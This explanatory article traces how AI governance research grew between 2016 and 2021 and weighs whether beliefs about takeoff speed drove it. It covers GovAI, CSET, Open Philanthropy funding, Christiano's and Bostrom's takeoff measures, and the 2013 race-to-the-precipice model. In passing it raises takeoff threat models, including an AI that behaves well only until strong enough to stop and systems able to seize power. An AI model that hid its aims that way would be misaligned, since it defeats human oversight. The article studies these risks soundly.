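# The growth of AI governance research before ChatGPT (2016–2021) and what drove it

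## What grew between 2016 and 2021, and why is the cause disputed?

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, as well as the study of them. Between 2016 and 2021, one branch of that study, which deals with very powerful future systems, grew from a few academics into a small profession with its own institutes and a wealthy funder.

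The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were central to the growth. GovAI traces its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016 and a programme at Oxford in 2017. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the centre itself in 2018 within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom led. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, opened in 2019 with Jason Matheny as its director. The main funder of this work was Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Its AI grants were motivated by longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority.

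CSET was much larger than GovAI. By July 2022 it had more than 50 full-time staff and over $100 million to spend across five years, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, which is a discussion site for the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers). GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by the same date, according to the forum's entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Any explanation of where the money went therefore has to account mainly for CSET, a single think tank in Washington. The field's ideas need a separate explanation, because GovAI, by its own account, helped define the field with its 2018 research agenda.

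### The terms

AI safety is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Between 2016 and 2021, most of it was technical and centered on alignment, the problem of building systems that reliably do what their designers want, even when those systems become far more capable than the designers. AI governance addresses questions that solving alignment would leave open, such as who builds the systems, under what rules, and under how much pressure from competitors.

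The boundary between the two is loose. Muehlhauser wrote *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* in 2020, when he led Open Philanthropy's AI governance work. He counts laws, processes and politics as governance and adds that the institutions are "not just governments", so a company's internal rule about when to release a model would qualify. The goals he lists for his governance grants also include better methods for gaining high assurance in AI systems, which many people would classify as safety.

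Open Philanthropy worried about what it called transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined this roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which a technology can meet in any of several ways. AI could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that transforms the world. It could perform, at about human cost, the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016 (or more than half of world wages). Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself drive the transition.

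Under this definition, transformative AI need not have a humanlike mind, or even a general one. Muehlhauser's extreme example is a few narrow systems that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and cause an unintended nuclear war. The definition also does not specify how fast the change must happen. Karnofsky says only that AI might transform the economy "possibly quickly". A funder could therefore make transformative AI its top priority without holding any view about takeoff.

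Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) define a fast takeoff as one that takes days, weeks or months, and a slow takeoff as one that takes years or decades. A slow takeoff is also called a gradual takeoff. Timelines are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive.

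People often confuse how soon AI will arrive with how suddenly it will advance. For example, one person might expect nothing remarkable until 2060, then a leap from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within a week. Another might expect human-level AI by 2030, after years of useful and increasingly profitable systems, and then a further decade before anything far beyond it.

People hold views of both kinds. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) was "probably 5–25 years" away. He expected it to come from a method nobody has yet discovered, and thought that as little as 0 to 30 person-years of research might then separate a seemingly irrelevant system from superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that many people at the company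 thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. Some also expect a late and gradual transformation. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, places it "later this century" and expects many sectors of society to adjust together as AI improves in small steps.

Forecasters who build models also treat the questions separately. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a median date of 2032 for a superhuman coder. One of its forecasters separately estimates a 60% chance that takeoff, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, takes less than three years.

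AI timelines and takeoff speed may still be correlated, though people disagree about the direction. Altman thought that shorter timelines made a slow takeoff more likely. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note, argues the opposite, that takeoff will probably be slower if AI arrives later. So a change in someone's timelines is poor evidence that their view of takeoff has changed, and it matters which of the two a founder or funder was talking about.

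### The dates

Some researchers were working on governance questions before any of the institutes existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, October 2013), an FHI technical report, modelled a race in which rival teams have a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. Open Philanthropy began its AI grantmaking around 2015 and 2016, according to Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), the best-known written case for gradual takeoff, argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI itself, and that the worse version will already transform the world.

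| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3 July 2014 | Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain. The book argues that AI far beyond human ability would be hard to control |
| 12 August 2014 | Cotton-Barratt and Ord publish their essay on takeoff speeds |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy publishes a first, brief investigation of AI risk |
| 6 May 2016 | Karnofsky defines transformative AI and announces that AI risk will be a major priority for the foundation that year |
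| 2016 | The Global Politics of AI Research Group starts at Yale |
| 2017 | The Governance of AI Program starts at Oxford |
| 2018 | Dafoe founds GovAI within FHI and publishes its research agenda |
| 2018 | Christiano publishes *Takeoff speeds* |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy grants $55 million to establish CSET |
| 28 February 2019 | Georgetown University announces CSET to the public |
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy makes a grant to GovAI |
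| June 2021 | GovAI leaves Oxford and becomes an independent non-profit |
| 25 August 2021 | CSET announces a new grant agreement that takes its funding above $100 million over five years |
| 29 October 2021 | GovAI announces its relaunch |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

The table omits one large grant because its exact date is uncertain. Sometime after May 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,537,600 over two years for GovAI to fund research and train people who wanted to enter the field. This was most of the money GovAI had received from the foundation by July 2022.

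### The claim

GovAI and CSET existed years before ChatGPT, so its release cannot have led anyone to found them. One explanation for the growth is that something else changed among people worried about advanced AI, and an obvious candidate is their view of how takeoff would happen.

In the older picture of takeoff, which Byrnes describes and still largely accepts, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, in a world that has made no preparations. Laws and treaties could do little in that scenario. If takeoff lasts years, governments can see it happening and respond. According to this explanation, the shift in opinion from sudden to gradual takeoff must have driven the governance turn, the movement of money and attention from technical work alone toward policy, institutions and governments.

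The argument rules out ChatGPT as the cause, because a product that OpenAI released in November 2022 did not lead anybody to open a think tank in January 2019. But this doesn't show that beliefs about takeoff were the cause, because at least three other candidates remain: beliefs about timelines, events in AI and geopolitics, and the supply of money and people. All of them could have been at work before 2019. The dates would fit the claim that only timelines mattered just as well.

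There is some evidence for this rival explanation, because a funder cited its beliefs about AI timelines as a reason for its priorities at the start of the period. In the 2016 post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He wrote that without this view, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area for the foundation, but he would not have ranked it as highly. This doesn't settle the matter, since he was explaining the priority of AI risk as a whole and not the share that went to governance.

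The dating test can also be used against the takeoff explanation. Christiano's essay appeared two years after the Yale group started and a year after the Oxford programme, so it did not prompt either of them. Ideas about takeoff could still have had an influence before the essay, however. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention "considerable discussion" of the likely speed of takeoff as early as 2014, and people may well have changed their minds in conversation long before anyone wrote up the case.

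Evidence for the claim would have to show that someone who founded or funded an institute first changed their mind about the speed of takeoff and then acted at least partly for that reason. A belief that stayed the same throughout can't by itself explain why the growth began around 2016 and not in 2012, although it could matter a great deal once money arrived. The word "must" in the claim rules out a combination of causes, but beliefs could easily have determined what people wanted to study while the budget determined how many of them could.

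### Two events under one name

The term "governance turn" also conflates two events that involved different people. Between 2016 and 2021, a small number of scholars and philanthropists founded a research field, writing mainly for officials, companies and each other. AI risk entered mass politics later, after ChatGPT.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, shows why the difference matters. From 2017 to 2020, while GovAI and CSET were getting started, MIRI focused mainly on technical alignment research. It turned to governance only in 2023. MIRI (2024) explained that it now expected to rank policy and communications above research, mainly because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and because the public and policymakers had proved more receptive than it expected. It listed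 ChatGPT's release among the developments that had widened the range of views people could take seriously.

MIRI gave ChatGPT as part of the reason for its turn to governance, and it made that turn without first coming to expect a gradual takeoff. If anything, the new language models had made some of its staff more pessimistic about how few further advances a world-destroying system would need. ChatGPT came too late to explain the founding of the field, but it is a leading candidate for the cause of the second event.

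By the autumn of 2026 that second event had reached American elections. Curi (2026) reported a $4 million advertising campaign to test how far anxiety about AI would move voters, in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In the November midterms, the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

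It is less clear how much AI mattered to the vote for Congress. A Republican pollster told Mills's panel that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap, since a voter can call many things a major factor but has only one main reason. Either way, pollsters were asking the public about AI in a national election, which they had not been doing when GovAI and CSET were founded.

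Cotton-Barratt and Ord predicted something like this in 2014. They wrote that in a slow takeoff, concern about AI safety would probably spread through society because people would see the issue as imminent, and that it might eventually draw as much support as work on climate change. Their prediction is about what happens when AI actually advances gradually and in public view. It could come true in full even if the claim about the institutes is wrong and what a few people believed about takeoff years earlier had nothing to do with the founding of GovAI or CSET.

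## Why would beliefs about takeoff speed change how much governance matters?

A parliament can take years to pass a law, and the agency that enforces it needs more time to hire people who understand the subject. A gradual takeoff would leave governments time to respond, so it seems natural that someone who expects one should care more about governance than someone who expects a sudden takeoff.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same premises and people use "fast" and "slow" in incompatible ways.

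### Measuring takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days. He chose these categories because each gives people different ways to respond. A slow takeoff gives humanity time to adapt, but in a fast one "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so the outcome depends on earlier preparations.

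Bostrom's categories don't match the ones that Cotton-Barratt and Ord used. They would call a three-month takeoff fast and a three-year takeoff slow, while Bostrom would call both moderate.

Bostrom's case for expecting speed starts from a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter with a given amount of effort. Suppose recalcitrance stays constant. While human researchers supply a steady effort, the system improves by the same amount every year. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to supply most of the effort for its own improvement. From then on, effort grows with the system's intelligence, so its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls, growth is even faster.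 Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one.

In *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to that chapter, Grace (2014) argued that this case was weak. She pointed out that people often put more effort into promising projects, but the projects don't usually come to supply most of their own inputs. In her hypothetical example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the feedback loop is tiny and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times faster. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, quotes a different objection from the economist Robin Hanson. He thinks intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is no single place where one project could improve it and leave the rest of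 the world behind.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) raises a more recent objection to the idea that a fast takeoff would run through new physical technology. When the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent that acts at random soon finds something that works, and in one modelled scenario superintelligence speeds up progress only 1.8 times. When the tasks are hard, intelligence helps more, but somebody still has to test the hypotheses in physical experiments, which takes time.

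In 2018, Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic output rather than intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same should hold for other periods with the same ratio, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

To double in four years, output must grow by about 19% a year on average. At 3% a year, which is roughly the recent rate, doubling takes a little over 23 years. Here are two invented growth paths, both starting from an output of 100:

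| Year | Growth, gradual path | Output at end of year | Growth, sudden path | Output at end of year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 20% | 132 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 25% | 165 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 30% | 215 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 50% | 322 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 100% | 644 | 150% | 290 |

On the gradual path, output more than doubles over the first four years but doesn't double within a single year until year 6. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff. On the sudden path, output rises by 16% in five years and then jumps from 116 to 290. This takeoff is fast because output had not doubled over any four-year period before the jump.

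The word "slow" is misleading here, because a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense means more upheaval, and earlier. At the end of year 5, the economy on the gradual path is nearly three times as large as the one on the sudden path.

A slow takeoff may not give governments much warning either. A calculation in *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Without growth in human output, the world economy would grow by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before AI output catches up with human output, then double in the following year. Growth over the four years comes to 98%, and ordinary growth in human output would bring it above 100%. This counts as a slow takeoff because the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles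 in one. Yet economic statistics would have looked fairly normal until about two years before the economy began to double annually. If AI output grew much more than threefold a year, the takeoff would be fast.

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts looked for historical cases that would fail the generalized test. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when world output doubled in 1,000 years without ever having doubled in 4,000, and a probable second case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Estimates for such early periods are very rough, but it found no later cases. A fast takeoff would therefore be almost unprecedented by this measure, which is some evidence against it, but only if AI resembles earlier technologies.

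Christiano's test can also miss what a government would most want to know. A company might build a system capable of seizing power before it had sold enough to affect world output. Or AI might enrich the world for a decade and then go from human level to superintelligence in a week, which would be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's. A later Open Philanthropy report measured capability more directly, defining takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

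By late 2026 the question was still open. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. That looks like the start of Bostrom's feedback loop, but it followed years of visible and economically important AI, as Christiano expected.

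### From gradual takeoff to governance

The argument that a gradual takeoff makes governance more valuable has three premises: people have time to react while takeoff is under way, they can see warnings, and several developers matter, not only the first. If all three are true, governments and the public can influence the outcome.

The premise about time is the most plausible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that safety researchers today don't know what form advanced AI will take, so much of their work may be useless. During a slow takeoff they would have a much better idea, which could make their work several times more valuable. The same seems true of rules, because regulators can hardly write a sensible standard for a system that nobody has designed, but they can once their staff can test it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly argues that time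 during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it would be worth giving up some time before takeoff to get more during it.

That essay also describes how a policy could backfire. If governments banned large training runs for a few years while chips kept improving, developers would have unused computing power when the ban ended and could scale up very quickly. The ban would then have delayed takeoff but also shortened it. So someone who believes gradual takeoff is safer need not support every measure that slows AI down.

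Warnings are less dependable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that visible progress could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. But people might also live with increasingly capable AI for years, see no catastrophe, and decide that the worriers had exaggerated. The public also can't react to progress it doesn't see. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat how fast AI capabilities will grow and how fast AI will transform society as separate disputes. They consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator of rapid gains and think AI companies are best placed to track it. A takeoff that looks gradual to a company's own staff could therefore seem quite sudden to everyone else.

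A slow takeoff also leaves room for more developers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the creators of a commercial system to license copies of it, and competitors to have time to catch up. Governance then matters more because a law can apply to every laboratory, including the careless ones that a single careful laboratory can't protect the world from. Cotton-Barratt and Ord aren't sure that having many powerful actors is good overall. It would roughly preserve the existing balance of power and make the world less dependent on any single AI, which might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop. But it would also mean more competitors with a reason to hurry.

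Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only about the value of governance during takeoff. The researchers who founded institutes between 2016 and 2021 were working before takeoff, possibly decades before. If takeoff is gradual and thousands of people join the effort once the danger is obvious, the work of a few early researchers makes less difference.

For safety research, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended that people generally focus on fast takeoff scenarios, even though slow ones are more desirable, because much less work will happen in a fast one. As a rough illustration, suppose the value of an extra hour of work is inversely proportional to the hours other people contribute, and a slow takeoff attracts 100 times as many hours as a fast one. An hour of work today is then worth 100 times more in the fast case. Even at a probability of only 10%, fast takeoff would account for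 about 11 times as much of that hour's expected value as slow takeoff (0.1 × 1 against 0.9 × 0.01).

They made an exception for strategic direction. Decisions made today might change how likely a fast takeoff is, so a strategist who assumes one would overlook the chance to prevent it. They thought people should generally push for slower takeoffs, and that the AI safety community had perhaps not given this enough weight. Governance could be one way to make a slower takeoff more likely.

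Another objection to the calculation is that latecomers could not replace early governance work. Experts need years to gain the trust of officials, and new institutions need years to become competent. A large increase in funding in the middle of takeoff would not buy that experience. This is plausible, but it is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from gradual takeoff alone.

### Dafoe's three perspectives

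Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) gave the fullest account from inside the field of how beliefs about AI should direct money and attention. It described three perspectives, which Dafoe thought were compatible.

The superintelligence perspective is about one or a few AI agents with abilities vastly beyond those of people. Dafoe says it is most useful for scenarios with a fast takeoff. The ecology perspective is about a diverse population of AI systems, some more like services or corporations than minds, which might together outperform people at important tasks. From the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even fairly mundane systems could alter wages, surveillance, market power and the military balance. Dafoe says most economists and policy analysts see AI roughly this way.

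The perspectives draw attention to different sorts of harm. Someone who imagines a single dangerous agent tends to look for misuse or an accident, where a particular person could have prevented the damage just before it happened. Dafoe adds structural risk, for which it is hard to hold any one person responsible. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and no engineer could have prevented these by being more careful. His AI example is that better sensors and processing of satellite images could make a country's nuclear weapons easier to find, and so make a first strike more tempting. This could happen without anyone building superintelligence or making a mistake in the ordinary sense.

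Dafoe therefore advised that the more someone worries about superintelligence, especially if it comes from rapid self-improvement that starts soon, the more they should concentrate investment on technical safety and on the few groups most likely to build it. Those groups need a good culture, good organisation and people who understand safety. The more weight someone gives to the other perspectives, the more they should expect existing social systems to shape the outcome, and the more they should work with social scientists and policymakers. He wanted the field to be a "Metropolis" with dense connections to these communities rather than an isolated "Island".

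Dafoe's argument is close to the claim that gradual takeoff favours governance, but it differs in two ways. First, his condition for concentrating on leading developers is that rapid self-improvement will happen soon, so a person could move towards the Metropolis by changing their mind about either speed or timing. Second, he sees governance problems in the superintelligence perspective too. Developers in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners, and whoever wins will need some arrangement for controlling the system and sharing its benefits, a problem Dafoe calls constitution design.

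He did not ask the field to choose. Because he was very uncertain about which perspective would matter most, he recommended a broad portfolio, and he estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lay in something other than its written findings. It trained people, gave them authority and put them in touch with each other. He thought any detailed plan for international control of AI, written many years ahead, was "almost guaranteed to fail". H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 turned on personalities, espionage and technical details that he could not have foreseen. What helps in such a moment is a supply of competent people whom the powerful already trust. On this view a governance institute is worth having under almost any belief about takeoff, and a funder doesn't need to settle the question first. (The essay appeared two years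 after Dafoe founded GovAI, so it is not direct evidence of what he thought at the time.)

### Why a fast takeoff could make governance more urgent

Bostrom's remark about earlier preparations can support governance work just as well as discourage it. If governments can't pass laws during takeoff, they have to pass them beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument at length. Forethought expects an explosion of AI capability to bring many challenges faster than human institutions can handle them, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Aligned superintelligent AI could help with some of these challenges, but others would arrive before it did. Some solutions are possible only in advance, such as an agreement to share power after AGI, which countries and companies may accept while none of them knows who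 will win.

Governance research of this sort existed at the start of the period. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a chapter whose first version dates from 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) identify what would be distinctive about policy given the prospect of superintelligence, and derive from this a set of considerations that should get extra weight. They treat superintelligence as a source of political problems, though others might have seen it as a reason to leave politics aside.

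A reader fully convinced by the picture of takeoff in Bostrom's book could have concluded that the world needed more people working on governance. Brundage praised the book's analysis of AI safety but found its closing chapters on society "fairly abstract", with few concrete suggestions. The book held that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and that AI projects should collaborate, but Brundage complained that Bostrom did not explain how competing companies could be induced to do so.

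The other reason for urgency is the race to be first, which careful engineers cannot stop by themselves. Armstrong and colleagues modeled this race in 2013.

### The race model

A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

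A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can gain much more by dropping its precautions than by being skilled.

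Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium in three cases that differ in what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The calculation is easiest to follow with two teams and with µ and *e* both equal to 1.

Suppose first that neither team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering it by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(2*e*). If µ and *e* are both 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is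 1/2.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), which here is *x*/2. The more capable team always wins. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's average safety level is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between the teams matters. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. At *e* = 1, this is the most caution it can take and still stay level with a rival that takes no precautions. The average gap between two random numbers is 1/3, so the average safety level is also 1/3 and the risk of disaster is again 2/3.

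Other values in the same formulas show what changes the danger:

| Situation | No information | Each team knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about µ, since it depends mostly on the technology. But governance can reduce enmity by helping governments and companies build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects. Mergers also reduce the number of teams. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about how capable anyone is.

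The model has no variable for takeoff speed, but it assumes that the first AI is very powerful and that the race ends when one team wins. These assumptions suit a fast takeoff better than a gradual one, in which the runner-up still has time to affect the outcome. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper on GovAI's website, partly relaxes them by varying how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In its model, more decisive races are at least as dangerous under most conditions, and usually more so. When capabilities are public, teams compete less if they learn they are far apart and cut corners on safety if they learn they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when races are highly decisive, and it makes everyone safer when they are less so.

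A fast takeoff is one reason a small lead might be decisive, since the leader could pull away before anyone caught up. If so, beliefs about takeoff speed would affect whether a governance researcher recommends secrecy or openness, but would not determine whether the researcher had useful work to do.

Governance research did not need a belief in gradual takeoff to get started. At FHI, Bostrom had argued that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord approved of the AI safety community's focus on fast scenarios, yet the institute published the race model and later housed GovAI. A belief in gradual takeoff might still have helped the research grow or changed what people studied.

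### What each explanation predicts

If beliefs about takeoff speed mainly affect the kind of governance people pursue, then the existence of an institute is weak evidence about those beliefs. The founders' stated reasons and choice of research topics should be better evidence. Separating the effect of takeoff beliefs from that of timelines requires a statement that mentions one without the other. The size of an organisation is mainly evidence about money and political demand.

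Several causes may have worked together, so for each one the table describes what we would expect to find if it had been the main cause.

| Explanation | Dates | Stated reasons | Research content | Which bodies grew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual takeoff | Growth follows a change of mind about speed, in private debate or after Christiano's essay of 2018 | Founders and funders mention time to react, visible warnings or many developers | Regulation, public opinion, economic disruption and structural risks | Bodies that study society broadly or advise governments, at the expense of purely technical groups |
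| Short timelines and high stakes | Growth follows earlier forecasts or a new judgement of the stakes, whatever people believe about speed | Founders and funders mention how soon AI might arrive, how much it could change and how few people work on it | Preparation for advanced AI, including races and the conduct of leading developers | Technical safety groups and governance groups together |
| Outside events | Growth follows soon after particular advances in AI or political developments | Founders and funders cite those events or demand from officials | The subjects of the events, such as national competition or military AI | Bodies close to governments, including many with no connection to longtermism |
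| Supply of money and people | Growth follows large grants and the availability of particular leaders | Funders mention available money, trusted people and the need to train more | Whatever the available researchers know best | Bodies with a trusted leader and a rich funder, along with the funder's other causes |
| ChatGPT | Growth begins after 30 November 2022 | Founders and funders cite ChatGPT or the public reaction to it | Language models, their release and their misuse | New bodies, and older ones that turn to policy late |

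## How was the Centre for the Governance of AI founded, and what did it study?

GovAI began when Dafoe, then at Yale, switched his research to AI. He had previously studied peace between great powers and how reputation and honour can motivate wars, according to *Allan Dafoe*, a short biography from the Oxford Martin School. He had been interested in AI since he was an undergraduate, when he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that projected computing power growing past the capacity of a human brain. He planned to work on the subject once he had tenure. Until then, he reassured his friends that there was still time, because machines were worse than people at the board game Go.

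That reassurance stopped working in 2016, when the AI company DeepMind revealed AlphaGo. Dafoe decided he couldn't wait for tenure and contacted Bostrom at FHI. He told this story in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers service for effective altruists, published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). People tend to tidy up such stories afterwards, but he told this one within about two years, so it is fairly good evidence that an event in AI prompted the founding. He was already interested in AI, but AlphaGo changed his view of how soon he had to act. His story doesn't depend on how long takeoff would last.

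Dafoe thought that AlphaGo and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had drawn other people in too. He said governance research was about two years behind technical safety research because AI researchers noticed the problem before social scientists did. Not long before, even AI researchers had kept their interest almost secret. He repeated a story about a PhD student and a supervisor who ran into each other at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. Neither had known that the other cared about the subject.

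The Yale group of 2016 led to the Oxford programme of 2017 and then to GovAI in 2018, but the last step was largely a change of name. GovAI explained in its 2018 annual report that it now called itself a "Center" partly to signal how much it had grown and planned to grow. In its 2025 report, it wrote "Ten years on from our founding", counting from the Yale group rather than from 2018. The causes of its founding must therefore date from 2016 or earlier.

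Open Philanthropy made its first grants for this work after the group had started. In July 2017 it recommended two gifts to Yale, together worth $299,320. They paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as Dafoe's move to Oxford and his salary and health insurance while he worked at FHI.

### Disentanglement research

By September 2017, Carrick Flynn was managing FHI's AI strategy programme and had led the institute's recruitment for more than a year. He had arrived about two years earlier as an office manager on a three-week contract. He argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) that the field was mainly short of people who could do what he called disentanglement research.

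Flynn admitted he had made up the term. He meant research on questions so vague and entangled that nobody had yet settled on the concepts or methods for answering them. The researcher's job is to separate these questions until other people can work on them. Flynn's model for this work was Bostrom, whose writing on advanced AI had turned a general worry into a set of questions that others could study.

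Ben Garfinkel, who later became GovAI's director, supplied an example for one of Flynn's endnotes, the question of how AI could plausibly develop and how the policy implications of each path would differ. Garfinkel thought AI's development would probably resemble neither a steady improvement nor a sudden jump. People who had argued about this for years still found it hard to explain their views to each other because terms such as "AGI" and "recursive self-improvement" were vague. With a good list of scenarios, a researcher could at least say that a policy would help in two of them and not in a third.

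Flynn attributed the shortage partly to the skill itself, which seemed rare and not closely related to other talents. He knew no way to recognise it in advance except by a record of such work, which few people had. He had tried the work himself and failed, and his advice to beginners was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". An institute could not solve this problem simply by hiring clever graduates. FHI was also short of managers and administrators, with four operations jobs to fill within a few months.

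Flynn thought this was delaying nearly everything else. He did not know whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up national AI laboratories, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A wrong choice would be hard to reverse, since it is difficult to pass the opposite of a law you have just lobbied for. He considered only three recommendations robust: governments should fund safety research, commit themselves to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He thought most people who wanted to help should build careers in influential places, especially the US government, and be ready to act once the strategy was clearer.

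Some people who reviewed Flynn's draft doubted that disentanglement was so central, because they thought the field already had more well-defined questions to answer than he suggested. One reader replied that delay also has drawbacks, because less careful people will recommend policies in the meantime and gain the reputation and contacts that make officials listen to them later. Another reader asked why FHI was trying to train effective altruists in all these subjects when it could consult professors who had already mastered them.

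In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe agreed that disentangling was the highest priority but thought it was hard to do at scale. He believed researchers had found enough manageable questions for "normal science" to begin, and he suggested historical case studies, economic models of races, forecasting and research on public opinion. GovAI's later publications look much more like Dafoe's list than like Flynn's description of Bostrom. Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

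The post still shows that in 2017 the person in charge of recruitment at FHI thought the field lacked suitable researchers and managers. He did not list money among its main constraints.

### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe made his own attempt at disentangling in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. He wrote a first draft in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. It is 53 pages long and consists mostly of questions.

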